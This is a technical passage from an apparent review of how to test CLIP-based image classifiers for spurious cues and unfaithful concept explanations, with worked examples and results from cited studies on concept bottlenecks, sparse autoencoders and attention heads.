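| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing five maps eliminated almost all of the accuracy loss caused by the logo. On the original photos, the classifier scored about 85% with or without those maps, so ordinary test accuracy did not reveal that a logo would lower one version's score by 4.5 points and barely affect the other's. The similar scores also suggest that the logo was not necessary for the original 85%, since the trucks themselves or some other cue could support the same score.

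The repair worked for one kind of logo on one set of classes. Removing 20 maps lowered accuracy by almost four points, so some of those maps must have carried useful information. Anyone trying this on another classifier should use separate photos to choose how many maps to remove, and check that tasks that require reading still work.

### Cues that people cannot see

A tester can find a logo by looking through the photos, but some cues are invisible. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., ICCV 2025) examined 47 image encoders for traces of the camera and of later processing. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the embeddings to predict how strongly an image had been compressed as a JPEG, sharpened or resized. Encoders trained on image–text pairs, such as CLIP, retained the most information about this processing, and for some of them the classifiers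 were more than 80% accurate. Guessing among the six levels of JPEG compression would be right about 17% of the time.

To test whether embeddings contain information about the camera, the researchers masked the central 90% of each photo so that the classifier couldn't rely on the photo's subject. With most of the image–text encoders, a linear classifier could still tell smartphone photos from others more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. SigLIP's embeddings contained less of this information.

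Traces of image compression can change which images count as similar. Ramos and colleagues gave each test image the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, and varied the compression of the neighbours. In one example from an image–text model, four of the ten nearest images belonged to the right class when all the images had the same compression. The number rose to eight when only the right class shared the test image's compression, and fell to two when only the wrong classes did. Those arrangements are extreme, and when compression was assigned at random, accuracy was typically only slightly below its usual level.

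The team also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and searched for each photo's partner. Some models found the partner almost every time when the other candidates came from a different type of camera than the search photo, but the success rate could fall below 85% when they came from the same type.

The study compared images with one another, so it doesn't show that compression changes zero-shot labels. Suppose compression adds a small vector d to the image vector. If we ignore the change in the image vector's length, the gap between the scores of two labels with text vectors t₁ and t₂ of length 1 changes in proportion to d · (t₁ − t₂). If compression moves the image equally towards both texts, the label stays the same. Compression can affect the label if, for example, product photos on the web tend to be compressed differently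 from holiday snaps and CLIP has learned to associate that difference with certain words.

Image–text encoders may keep so much of this information because CLIP-type training doesn't normally use strongly altered images. Models that learn from images alone are usually trained to give similar vectors to heavily altered copies of the same picture, with changed colours and crops. When Ramos and colleagues added such alterations to the training of an image–text model, its embeddings contained less information about processing.

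A tester can check a zero-shot classifier for this problem by saving every test photo at two levels of JPEG quality and counting how many predicted labels change. If photos of different classes come from different websites or cameras, the tester can also give them all the same size and compression before comparing accuracy between classes. This won't remove traces of earlier processing, so a better test set would include photos of every class from every source.

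## Check whether scores for named concepts track those concepts

Covering a logo or changing a background tests one cue at a time. Someone who wants a fuller account of a prediction may prefer a list of the properties that CLIP detected, such as "a red crest" or "a short beak". CLIP can score an image for any phrase like these by cosine similarity, as in the earlier example of stripes, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that the score for "a red crest" depends on whether the image shows one.

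### How a concept bottleneck uses the scores

A *concept bottleneck model* predicts the class from concept scores alone. If an image's scores are c₁, c₂ and so on, the score of class k is

Σⱼ wₖⱼ · cⱼ + bₖ

The model learns the weights wₖⱼ and the constants bₖ from labelled images. A user can then see how much each concept added to a class's score. With a weight of 10, for example, a crest score of 0.30 adds 3 points to the score for "cardinal".

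Early concept bottleneck models needed people to mark the concepts in the training images. As Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues explain in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), CLIP's scores made this unnecessary. The concept names usually come from a language model that describes what each class looks like, or from a dataset that lists the parts of each object.

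A bottleneck can classify well even if its concept scores don't track the named concepts. One reason is that a score can encode the class instead of the property. On the web, captions that mention red crests often accompany photos of cardinals, so the vector for "a red crest" may be close to photos of cardinals in general, even those where the crest is hidden. Such a score is more useful for predicting the class than a real crest detector, which would miss the cardinals with hidden crests.

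The other reason is algebraic. Suppose image vectors have two coordinates, (x, y), and the concept vectors are (1, 0) for "a red crest" and (0.6, 0.8) for "a long tail". If the best classifier for some class uses only y, the bottleneck can reproduce it exactly:

1.25 · (0.6x + 0.8y) − 0.75 · x = y

The weights would be the same if the two vectors had other names, so they don't by themselves show that a long tail counts for the class and a red crest counts against it. In general, a bottleneck with as many linearly independent concept vectors as CLIP's embeddings have coordinates can copy any linear classifier on those embeddings. Limiting the number of concepts per class makes this harder, but many bottlenecks have thousands of concepts to choose from.

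### Testing a concept within one class

To find out whether a score tracks its concept, a tester needs images that differ in the property but belong to the same class.

1. Choose a property that is visible in only some photos of a class, such as the crest of a cardinal.
2. Have people mark whether it is visible in each photo, without seeing CLIP's scores.
3. Compute the AUROC over all the photos, then again within the class.
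4. Mask the property and see whether the score falls. Mask an equally large patch elsewhere on the object for comparison.

In a hypothetical test of the score for "a red crest", the score varies slightly at random within each species, regardless of the crest.

| Photos | Crest visible? | Typical score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cardinals | Yes | 0.30 |
| 10 cardinals | No | 0.30 |
| 50 sparrows | No | 0.20 |

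The overall AUROC is the chance that a random photo with a crest scores higher than a random photo without one. Five times in six, the photo without a crest shows a sparrow, and the cardinal with the crest scores higher. One time in six, it shows another cardinal, and each photo is equally likely to score higher. The overall AUROC is therefore 5/6 + 1/12, or about 0.92, while the AUROC among cardinals alone is 0.5.

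Adding more species inflates the overall AUROC further. With 199 other species that lack red crests and 50 photos of each, it would exceed 0.999, even though the score still couldn't detect a crest.

The within-class AUROC is informative only with enough photos. With 40 positive and 10 negative photos, the AUROC of a score unrelated to the concept has a standard error of about 0.10, so a result of 0.65 could easily be due to chance. With 200 of each, the standard error is about 0.03.

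The second patch is a control, like the blank patch in the test for written words. If covering the crest lowers the crest score from 0.30 to 0.25, and covering part of the wing lowers it by the same amount, the score isn't specific to the crest.

### Nearly perfect classes from imperfect attributes

In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023), Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues built a bottleneck without concept annotations. They learned a linear map from the image vectors of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to those of CLIP's ViT-B/16, which let them compare the mapped vectors with CLIP's text vectors. They used these comparisons to score photos from RIVAL10, a ten-class dataset, on 28 attributes, then trained a linear layer to predict the class from the scores.

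The attribute scores had an AUROC of 0.8, and 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75. The bottleneck's class accuracy was 93.8%. A linear classifier given the true attribute labels reached 94.5%, so replacing those labels with much less accurate scores lowered class accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

Either leaked class information or averaging over noisy scores could explain this. Suppose two classes differ in ten attributes, each with an AUROC of 0.8 and with independent, normally distributed errors. Adding up the ten scores would pick the right class about 97% of the time. So the 93.8% could come from noisy scores that respond to their attributes. It could also come from scores that respond mainly to the class, because the 0.8 comes from comparing photos across classes.

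Moayeri and colleagues give one example of a score that varies correctly within a class. American lobster was among the ImageNet classes that best matched "red food", and the lowest-scoring photos in that class showed uncooked lobsters. This is some evidence that a text vector can track the colour of a whole object. But the image vectors came from other networks, most of which were better than CLIP at recognising colours, so the result may not hold for CLIP's own image encoder.

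### Colours that belong to another object

A score can reflect a property that is in the picture but belongs to a different object from the one named in the text. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) gave CLIP photos of fruit and vegetables on a white background, with five colour names as candidate labels. With one object in the photo, CLIP chose the right colour 92.9% of the time. They then made 494 images, each showing two different objects side by side, and named one of the objects in the text, as in "In this picture, the color of the lemon is purple."

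CLIP now chose the named object's colour only 1.1% of the time and the other object's colour 93.2% of the time. If it had simply been unable to match colours to objects, it should have chosen each colour about equally often.

Yamada and colleagues call this *concept association bias*. They suggest that CLIP treats the picture and the text as loose collections of concepts and scores text higher when it covers more of the picture. The word "lemon" already implies yellow, so adding "yellow" covers little more of the picture, whereas adding "purple" partly covers the eggplant.

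A toy calculation gives the same result. Let the first coordinate stand for lemons and everything associated with them, and the second for eggplants. A picture of both is (1, 1). If each noun counts as 1 and each colour as half of its usual object, the two texts are:

| Text | Vector | Cosine with the picture |
|---|---|---|
| "yellow lemon" | (1.5, 0) | 0.71 |
| "purple lemon" | (1, 0.5) | 0.95 |

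If this explanation is right, the bias should disappear when the colours aren't associated with the objects, because neither colour would then stand in for the missing noun. Yamada and colleagues tested this with generated pictures of fruit and vegetables in unnatural colours, such as a red lemon beside a green eggplant. CLIP chose the named object's colour 43.6% of the time and the other object's 51.7%, so it no longer strongly favoured the wrong colour, though it still failed to connect the colour with the object.

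The team also found a similar bias when the text paired an object with a part, such as a camera with a lens. In the colour test, CLIP models of very different sizes all gave the wrong object's colour at least 84% of the time. OFA, a model trained only to generate its output piece by piece, did so 7.8% of the time.

A high score for "a red crest" could therefore come from a photo that shows a brown crest and a red flower. A test of this concept should include such photos as negative cases, because they are rare among ordinary photos of cardinals and sparrows.

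### High scores for parts that are absent

Kazmierczak and colleagues measured how often scores in CLIP-based bottlenecks suggest a concept that isn't there, an error they call *concept hallucination*. They used ImageNet, the CUB bird photos and MonumAI, a collection of images of monuments in different architectural styles. The concepts were parts, such as paws, beaks and arches.

Each test used a concept for a part strongly linked to one class and absent from another. It compared the concept's average scores across three sets of photos: the first class with the part visible, the first class without it, and the second class. Each test repeated the sampling ten times. The *failure rate* is how often photos without the part scored higher on average than photos with it. A useless score would give a failure rate of about 50%.

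| | MonumAI | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked class, part visible | 18.16 | 15.58 | 19.35 |
| Linked class, part absent | 18.09 | 15.61 | 19.18 |
| Other class, part absent | 16.71 | 12.73 | 14.82 |
| Failure rate | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| AUROC within the linked class | 0.550 | 0.485 | 0.495 |
| Class accuracy of a bottleneck using these scores | 74.67% | 65.05% | 73.55% |

The average scores appear to be cosines multiplied by 100. On ImageNet, removing the part while keeping the class lowered the average by 0.17, and changing the class lowered it by another 4.36. The scores separated the classes fairly well but hardly changed with whether the part was visible. The bottlenecks still labelled most images correctly.

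Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that photos where a part is missing include many more close-ups, which tend to raise CLIP's scores. This could have cancelled out a real response to the part, so the true within-class AUROCs may be somewhat above 0.5. Masking the part in the same photo would remove this difference in framing.

The researchers also tried to improve the scores with a method called CHILI, which splits a CLIP score into contributions from components inside the image encoder, then gives more weight to components whose activity overlaps with outlines of the concept. Within-class AUROC rose to 0.587 on MonumAI, 0.533 on CUB and 0.596 on ImageNet, while class accuracy fell by less than a point on each. Choosing between the two versions by class accuracy would therefore favor the original, even though its concept scores were worse.

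On CUB, accuracy fell by only 0.15 points. Kazmierczak and colleagues say this suggests that signals from the bird itself dominate in this dataset. But the repaired scores still barely detect the bird's parts (AUROC 0.533), so accuracy may have held up because they still encode the species.

### What EZPC's tests establish

Ozdemir and colleagues call their concept-based version of CLIP, described earlier, EZPC. If v is the image vector, tₖ the text vector for class k and aⱼ the learned vector for concept j, its score for class k is

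Σⱼ (v · aⱼ)(tₖ · aⱼ)

A concept contributes a lot when both the image and the class name score highly on it. Each concept's vector aⱼ starts as CLIP's text vector for the concept's name. Training then balances a penalty that keeps these vectors near their starting points against another that makes the class probabilities match CLIP's.

Some of the resulting explanations contain things that aren't in the photo. For images labelled "sea", the top concepts included a beach and reefs, but also a hammock and a paddleboard. Ozdemir and colleagues acknowledge that the hammock and paddleboard reflect associations with the class. For "cardinal", they averaged the concepts over nine photos and got "a red crest on the head" and "a red head", along with "a pack of dholes" (wild dogs) and "a hard, red exterior". They suggest that noise in CLIP's embeddings or gaps in the concept list may be the cause.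 The supplement has other examples, such as "a cemetery on the property" for a maple tree.

The paper and its supplement also report several quantitative and visual tests. We can work out what each test supports by imagining that we shuffled the concept names, so that the vector called "a red crest" was now called "a hammock", and ran the tests again.

| Test | Result | Would shuffling the names change it? |
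|---|---|---|
| Do the terms add up to EZPC's class score? | Always, by design | No |
| Does EZPC choose the same label as CLIP? | For 72.4% of images on ImageNet and 92.9% on a 100-class subset | No |
| Does removing the top ten concepts change EZPC's label? | In 16.9% of cases, against 1.4% for ten random concepts | No |
| Do the highest-scoring images fit the concept's name? | Yes, in the examples shown | Yes |
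| Does the heatmap for "a blue-gray body" fall on the bird? | In 96.7% of photos of one species, judged by the strongest patch | Yes |

The first three check which vectors produced the output, so they can support the claim that an explanation is faithful in that sense. But their results would be the same if the concepts had meaningless names, so they can't support the claim that the concepts themselves are faithful.

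The supplement presents the removal test as causal validation. Ozdemir and colleagues ranked the concepts by their contribution to a class score, subtracted the contributions of the top ten, and counted how often the label changed in 5,000 photos. It changed in 16.9% of them, compared with 1.4% when random concepts were subtracted. This difference is largely built into the procedure, because subtracting the largest terms from a sum must lower it more than subtracting random terms. It is more informative that 83.1% of the labels stayed the same. An average photo had 490 concepts with contributions above a low threshold, so a list of the top ten can leave out much of what supported the label.

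They conclude that CLIP itself uses these directions to make decisions. The test doesn't establish this, because it changes EZPC's score and not CLIP's. On ImageNet, the two systems give different labels for more than a quarter of the images. A more direct test would remove a concept from CLIP's image vector and then run ordinary zero-shot classification. If a is the concept's vector, scaled to length 1, the changed image vector is

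v′ = v − (v · a) a

The tester should compare the effect of removing the concept with the effect of removing other concepts. The learned vectors have an average pairwise cosine similarity of about 0.75, so removing one also removes much of what it shares with the rest.

The heatmap test gives some evidence about whether scores match the named concepts, but it covers only one species, the indigo bunting, and one concept chosen to fit it. For a deliberately wrong concept, "a red face", the strongest patch fell on the bird in only 1.7% of photos, so the heatmaps don't highlight birds regardless of the concept. But a score that responded to indigo buntings in general, rather than to their colour, would also pass. Female indigo buntings are mostly brown, so comparing scores for males and females would test whether the score tracks colour.

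Another result in the supplement raises doubts about the names. After training, a concept's vector had an average cosine of 0.651 with the text vector it started from, lower than the average of 0.692 between the original text vectors for two different concepts. But Ozdemir and colleagues describe the 0.651 as preserving the concept's meaning. Checking whether the names still fit would require comparing each learned vector with the original text vectors for all the concepts to see whether its own is still the closest.

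EZPC needed to move the vectors away from CLIP's text during training to reproduce CLIP's labels. With the original text vectors, the system got 1.3% of images right for classes in its training set and none for the classes left out.

### Random words in place of descriptions

Other classifiers leave CLIP's vectors unchanged but add descriptions to the class names. A language model writes several descriptions of each class, giving texts such as "waffle, which has a round shape". The class score is the average cosine similarity between the image and these texts. This often improves accuracy a little, and the descriptions can look like reasons for the label.

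Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested whether the meaning of the descriptions mattered by replacing them with random words and characters. These are the averages over eight datasets for a ViT-B/32:

| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34% |
| Descriptions written by GPT-3 | 58.56% |
| The same randomly chosen descriptions for every class | 58.16% |
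| Random words and characters | 58.57% |

The random text gave the same improvement as the real descriptions, but with two other CLIP models the real descriptions were ahead by 0.2 and 0.6 points. Roth and colleagues think the main benefit comes from averaging over many versions of the text, which gives a steadier estimate of the class's vector. When they used only the best-matching description for each class, accuracy fell, although a description that fits the image should have helped.

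The control shows that an accuracy gain can't validate the descriptions as explanations. Every text for the waffle class also contains the word "waffle", so a high cosine with "waffle, which has a round shape" may have little to do with the shape. The result doesn't show that CLIP ignores descriptions. Adding a broad category, as in "a photo of a food: a waffle", helped on average, and adding GPT-3's descriptions to the category and the random text raised accuracy from 59.47% to 60.21%.

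*Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024) addresses this problem by removing the class name from the descriptions. Random strings then don't improve accuracy, so any improvement must come from what the descriptions mean. This is a better test of whether CLIP can use the descriptions, but it doesn't show that CLIP detects the property described. For example, "has webbed feet" could help CLIP identify ducks on a lake even when their feet are underwater, because CLIP associates the phrase with ducks.

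### Descriptions of the surroundings

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Black Sheep in the Herd* that descriptions also sometimes fail to help because some of them describe an object's surroundings. When they asked a language model what a mountain bike looks like, the answers included trees and a road as well as wheels and a handle. They checked the descriptions by hand, using heatmaps on five images, and classed about 6% as spurious.

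They tested this on CLIP-based classifiers trained on a few labelled images per class. Removing the spurious descriptions raised average accuracy on new classes from 66.07% to 67.69% for a method that uses a language model, and from 65.30% to 67.66% for one that picks descriptions from a fixed vocabulary. Accuracy on the training classes rose by less than half a percentage point. Removing the same number of core descriptions would be a useful control, since a shorter list might raise accuracy for other reasons.

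Telling the language model to focus on the object itself reduced the share of spurious descriptions only from 6.06% to 5.76%, so anyone building a concept list has to check the output.

Tian and colleagues also used a concept bottleneck to rank the descriptions by weight. "Sea" and "lake" ranked near the top for fireboats, and "grass" and "path" for park benches. These rankings come from classifiers adapted to a few examples, so they don't show how zero-shot CLIP labels a fireboat. It's also unclear what the scores measure, so a high weight on "sea" could reflect visible water or just a score that encodes "fireboat".

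### When an unseen concept is an error

If a photo of a mountain bike has trees in the background, a high score for "trees" is correct, and the mistake is using the trees as evidence for a bike. A high score for "hammock" in a photo of the sea is a different problem, because the photo contains no hammock. Whether that score is an error depends on what the explanation is meant to report.

If the list is meant to show what CLIP detected in the photo, the hammock is an error. The error would be more serious in a medical classifier that listed "fluid in the lung" for an X-ray because the predicted disease often causes it. A doctor would take the fluid as a second finding that supports the diagnosis, when the classifier listed it only because it had predicted the disease. Bottlenecks also let a user correct a concept score and see how the class changes, and the same error undermines this. If the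 "fluid" score encodes the disease, setting it to zero removes evidence for the disease that had nothing to do with fluid.

If the list is meant to show what CLIP associates with the *label*, it can legitimately include concepts that aren't visible in the photo. EZPC's concepts for a close-up photo of a wallaby included "marsupial" and "Australia". Australia isn't visible in the photo, but it is a sensible association with the word "wallaby". It is misleading only when presented as something the photo shows.

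Each term in EZPC's formula is the image's score for a concept multiplied by the label's score, so an explanation could separate claims about the image from claims about the label by reporting the two scores in separate columns. For the label "sea", a high label score for "hammock" beside a low image score would be harmless, because it would only reflect knowledge about the word "sea". If the image score is also high, the tester can compare image scores for beach photos with and without hammocks. An AUROC near 0.5 on enough photos would mean that the image score reflects the beach rather than the hammock.

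## Trace and switch off components inside the model

A concept list contains only the cues someone thought to include. A language model asked to describe a garbage truck will mention wheels and a hopper, but probably not the logo that Kauffmann and colleagues traced with BiLRP in the corner of the photo. If the logo helped produce the label, an explanation built from the list would have to attribute the label to other cues. The alternative is to start from the components of CLIP's vectors, measure how much each one affects the score, and then look for names.

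In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) did this for CLIP models of four sizes, from ViT-B/32 to ViT-H/14. They found components that responded to clip art, video-game graphics, image captions, watermarks and car logos, few of which would appear in a list of object parts.

### Splitting an image vector into components

They trained a sparse autoencoder for each model on ImageNet photos. Its input is the class token's vector after the last layer, from which CLIP computes the image vector. If we call this input x, the autoencoder rewrites it as

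x = Σᵢ aᵢ dᵢ + b + e

Here dᵢ is the fixed direction of component i, and the activation aᵢ measures how strongly that component is present in the image. The vector b is the same for every image, and e is the part the autoencoder does not reproduce. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule for computing the activations, to make e small.

Each autoencoder had 30,000 components, but it kept only the 64 largest activations for each image and set the rest to zero. This limit favors components that each capture a pattern found in many photos, such as stripes or snow. The training does not require the pattern to be one that people have a word for.

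### The effect of one component on one photo

Let y be the cosine between the image and the label text. A component's effect is the amount by which y falls when its activation becomes zero. Removing each component in turn takes a separate calculation every time, so Dreyer and colleagues estimate the effect as the activation times the gradient:

Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as the activation changes. Multiplying it by the activation approximates how much removing the component would lower the score, and a single backward pass computes the gradients for all components.

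An older technique from research on language models, the *Logit Lens*, uses only the component's direction. It takes the cosine Lⱼ between that direction and the label text. If we leave out the normalisation and projection that CLIP applies to x, and give each direction a length of 1, the two measures are related by

Rⱼ = (aⱼ / ‖x‖) · (Lⱼ − y · cos(dⱼ, x))

In an invented example, a photo of a polar bear in a zoo has three components whose directions are at right angles to one another. The vector x has length 10, and the rest of it is unrelated to the text "polar bear". The cosine between x and the text is then (3 · 0.5 + 1 · 0.8)/10 = 0.23.

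| Component | Activation | Logit Lens | Activation × gradient | Actual fall on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White fur | 3 | 0.5 | 0.129 | 0.146 |
| Snow | 1 | 0.8 | 0.078 | 0.079 |
| Fence | 2 | 0 | −0.009 | −0.005 |

The Logit Lens ranks snow first because the snow component's direction is closest to the text. But this photo contains only a little snow, so the fur component raises the score more. In a photo with no snow, the snow component would have no effect, but its Logit Lens score would still be 0.8. The fence component is unrelated to the text but lowers the score slightly by turning the image vector away from "polar bear".

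These estimates add up to zero once we include the rest of the vector, because doubling every part of x leaves the cosine unchanged. They are therefore not shares of the 0.23. Like CCI's weights, they apply to one label at a time, so to compare "polar bear" with "brown bear", we subtract one label's estimates from the other's.

### Checking the estimates

Dreyer and colleagues checked the estimates with deletion and insertion tests like those for image regions, but they changed components instead of pixels and measured the cosine instead of accuracy. They used 5,000 photos from 100 ImageNet classes and switched off the ten highest-ranked components in the deletion test. Activation times gradient did better than the Logit Lens alone in both tests. Multiplying the Logit Lens score by the activation did about as well as activation times gradient in deletion but often worse in insertion, where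 the correction for the rest of the vector matters more.

The Logit Lens did best when the researchers ranked components by their average effect on random photos instead of photos of the class. So the direction carries information about what CLIP generally associates with a label, but it is a poor guide to a particular photo.

These tests are stronger than EZPC's removal test, described in the last section, because the formula keeps the error term e. Setting aⱼ to zero therefore changes CLIP's own vector rather than a simplified copy. But the tests measured the score for the correct label, so they don't show how often a removal would have changed CLIP's predicted label.

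### Searching for unexpected influence

The researchers then used the estimates to search for failures in ViT-B/16.

1. For each ImageNet class, compute every component's effect on the class score in about 200 photos of that class. Record the mean μ and the standard deviation σ.
2. Find photos of *other* classes that score about as high for this class name as its real members do.
3. In those photos, compute z = (Rⱼ − μ)/σ for each component, and flag the ones above 3.
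4. Inspect the flagged components by hand.

Suppose a component that responds to construction machinery adds 0.001 on average to the score for "crane" in photos of the bird, with a standard deviation of 0.002. If it adds 0.015 in a photo of a construction site, its z-score is 7, and the search flags it.

The cutoff of 3 is only a rough filter. If the effects followed a normal distribution, about one in 740 would exceed it by chance, and each photo has 64 active components. But a component that is inactive in most photos of a class doesn't have normally distributed effects. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a large enough sample removes the need for normality, by the central limit theorem, but that theorem applies to averages, not to the effect in a single photo. The findings therefore depend heavily on the manual inspection.

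It left more than 220 failure cases of four kinds. The last column shows how AUROC changed when the researchers used ImageNet's full class names and averaged over several phrasings. AUROC here is the chance that a real member of the class scores higher than a misleading photo.

| Cause | Cases | Change in AUROC with better label text |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words, such as "crane" | 76 | +0.151 |
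| Compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | +0.055 |
| Writing in the image | 21 | +0.117 |
| Spurious features | 57 | −0.005 |

About two thirds of the cases come from the wording of the labels. When a picture of a building site scores highly for "crane", the machinery component may be responding correctly, since "crane" can mean the machine. Better wording fixes some of these cases, but it had no measurable effect on spurious features. This difference helps diagnose a failing classifier, because if rewriting the label removes the error, the image evidence was probably not at fault.

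A high score for the wrong class doesn't always produce a wrong label, since another class may score higher. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) had already found actual misclassifications of this kind. They adjusted the inputs of an image generator to produce pictures that CLIP confidently assigned to a class and an ImageNet-trained network did not. CLIP labelled plain waffles "waffle iron", a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon" and a stone bridge "steel arch bridge". It made the same errors on real photos from the web. With the wooden spoon, CLIP recognised the spoon and the wood but not how the name combines them, much as it failed to connect the purple with the eggplant.

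### Where text matching did better

Dreyer and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the same embeddings and tested them on the same misleading photos. Zero-shot CLIP was better than these classifiers at separating real members of a class from photos that only contained a spurious feature, but considerably worse when the class name was ambiguous or the photo contained writing. Larger CLIP models did better throughout.

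This deserves as much attention as the 220 failures. Better wording can reduce those failures, but someone who reads only about them might instead train a classifier on the embeddings, which would introduce a problem that better wording can't reduce.

The choice of photos affected the comparison in both directions. The researchers found most of the cases by looking for failures of text matching, which put text matching at a disadvantage. But they also added 50 spurious features already known from ImageNet, which a classifier trained on ImageNet labels is especially likely to have learned. The finding still agrees with the comparison of the two kinds of classifier in *Beyond Accuracy*. The advantage of larger models is less certain, because the search used ViT-B/16 and the test therefore contains that model's weaknesses. The largest model also had different training data.

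### The melanoma classifier

Dreyer and colleagues took WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP model for images of skin lesions, and trained a linear classifier on its embeddings of 3,629 photos of melanoma and 4,000 of other lesions. Two of the components that contributed most to "not melanoma" responded to a red or pink tint in the background.

To test this, the researchers doubled the red values in the test photos, up to the maximum brightness.

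| | Original photos | Red added |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on melanomas | 80.5% | 59.9% |
| Accuracy on other lesions | 68.1% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 74.3% | 71.4% |

The average fell by only three points, while the share of melanomas that the classifier missed doubled from about 20% to 40%.

Doubling the red is a drastic change, and a damaged photo might push a classifier towards one answer for reasons other than redness. The researchers also retrained the classifier with redness as a less reliable clue. They estimated the direction of redness by subtracting the average embedding of the less red photos from that of the redder ones, using only lesions that weren't melanomas. They then shifted the training embeddings by random amounts along this direction. After retraining, adding red lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6, which makes it less likely that other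 damage to the photos caused the original drop.

After the repair, one of the red components counted *towards* melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues consider this legitimate if the component responds to redness in the lesion itself, but they didn't establish that it does. As with the COVID-19 classifier, the result concerns a trained classifier, not zero-shot CLIP.

### How the components get their names

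This method names components using a second model of the CLIP family, MobileCLIP-S2. It embeds the photos that activate a component most, averages their vectors, and compares the average with a list of ImageNet-21k class names. After subtracting the score of an empty text, it uses the best match as the component's name.

Using a second model to name the components is partly circular. Suppose a component in the first model responds to mountain streams. If the naming model has also learned to associate streams with the water ouzel, it may name the component "water ouzel". A user would then read that the label "water ouzel" rested on a water ouzel component, and would not see the shortcut. This can happen even if the two models share no training images, because captions across the web contain the same associations. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that spurious correlations may affect the naming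 model. A tester can check a suspicious name with photos of streams without birds, which should not activate a real water ouzel component.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) avoids using the second model by training a version of CLIP whose components respond to both images and words. Each component is named after the words that activate it most. This removes one source of error, but the method is still circular because the names come from the same associations being tested. One component that responded to images of British banknotes, buildings and food was activated mainly by the names of cities.

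Many components are also hard to name. Of the 30,000 for ViT-L/14, 17,455 were active in at least 20 photos, and most of these had low *clarity*, a measure of how alike the most activating photos are. Components with stronger activations tended to be clearer (correlation 0.75), which helps because they also tend to affect the score more. But the study used MobileCLIP-S2 to measure clarity as well. Because the study covered only the last layer, it can't show where in the network a cue entered.

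Looking at example photos isn't a reliable check either. On a CLIP ViT-B/32, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the photos that activated components of a trained autoencoder with those that activated components of one with random weights. In two of the four layers studied, some trained components were clearly more coherent than the random ones, but in the other two, many were ambiguous.

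Highlighting the most active patches can also mislead. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a component in a CLIP ViT-L/14 that was most active on a patch of floor. Tracing the activation back to the input showed that spilled pills and a frowning face had caused it, and they named the component "despair". They judged by hand that about 14 of the first 100 components in layer 22 were active somewhere other than on their cause. In an insertion test, the patches their tracing method selected restored a component's activation better than its most active patches did.

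A small reconstruction error is weak evidence that an autoencoder's components have been named correctly. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained nine autoencoders on patch vectors from SigLIP. The autoencoders reproduced 95% to 99% of the variation in those vectors. A language model then guessed each component's concept from captions of image regions and used the guess to predict the component's activations on other images. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was only 0.06 to 0.35, which may be partly because captions leave out visual detail. Across all the autoencoders in the study, including those for two other image encoders, this score was also largely unrelated to the usual measures of interpretability.

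### Switching off attention heads

Attention heads are parts of CLIP itself, unlike the components of an autoencoder, which belong to a second network. Each layer has several heads (12 in ViT-B, 16 in ViT-L), and each head mixes information from the patches differently. *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) scored the heads in the last four layers of six CLIP models by how well each head's descriptions fit a single concept.

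An existing algorithm, TextSpan, selects five short texts that best account for the variation in a head's output. ChatGPT then proposes one concept for the five, such as "locations". Three language models judge whether each text fits the concept, and the *Concept Consistency Score* is the number of texts, from 0 to 5, that all three accept. One of the researchers judged 100 of the texts and mostly agreed with the models.

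The score measures whether the texts are consistent with one another, not whether the head responds to the concept in photos. One head received the maximum score of 5 for "animals" with a set of texts that included "leopard print patterns", which could also describe a coat.

To see whether the consistent heads mattered, Madasu and colleagues zeroed the attention weights of every head that scored 5 and measured zero-shot accuracy. They did the same with the heads that scored 0 or 1. The head counts below are calculated from the shares they report.

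| Model | Heads off (consistent, inconsistent) | Test | All heads on | Consistent heads off | Inconsistent heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 10, 4 | CIFAR-10 | 78.10% | 63.93% | 76.44% |
| | | CIFAR-100 | 68.22% | 51.70% | 65.38% |
| LAION ViT-B/16 | 13, 6 | CIFAR-10 | 82.82% | 78.91% | 75.38% |
| | | CIFAR-100 | 76.92% | 65.55% | 72.51% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 16, 11 | CIFAR-10 | 86.94% | 86.29% | 85.97% |
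| | | CIFAR-100 | 78.28% | 75.66% | 77.55% |
| LAION ViT-L/14 | 21, 3 | CIFAR-10 | 88.29% | 86.48% | 88.19% |
| | | CIFAR-100 | 83.37% | 80.07% | 83.25% |

Switching off the consistent heads usually lowered accuracy more, but it also removed more heads. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, switching off the inconsistent heads lowered accuracy more in three of the six models, though not always by much. In LAION's ViT-B/16, switching off six inconsistent heads lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, while switching off 13 consistent ones lowered it by only 3.9.

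A better comparison is to switch off the same number of heads, chosen at random from those that didn't score 5. This lowered accuracy much less, averaged over five random choices. But six of the ten consistent heads in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 are in the last layer, where heads may matter more whatever their concept. Ten heads drawn at random from the other 38 would on average include only one or two from that layer. Choosing the random heads from the same layers as the consistent ones would show whether layer explains the difference.

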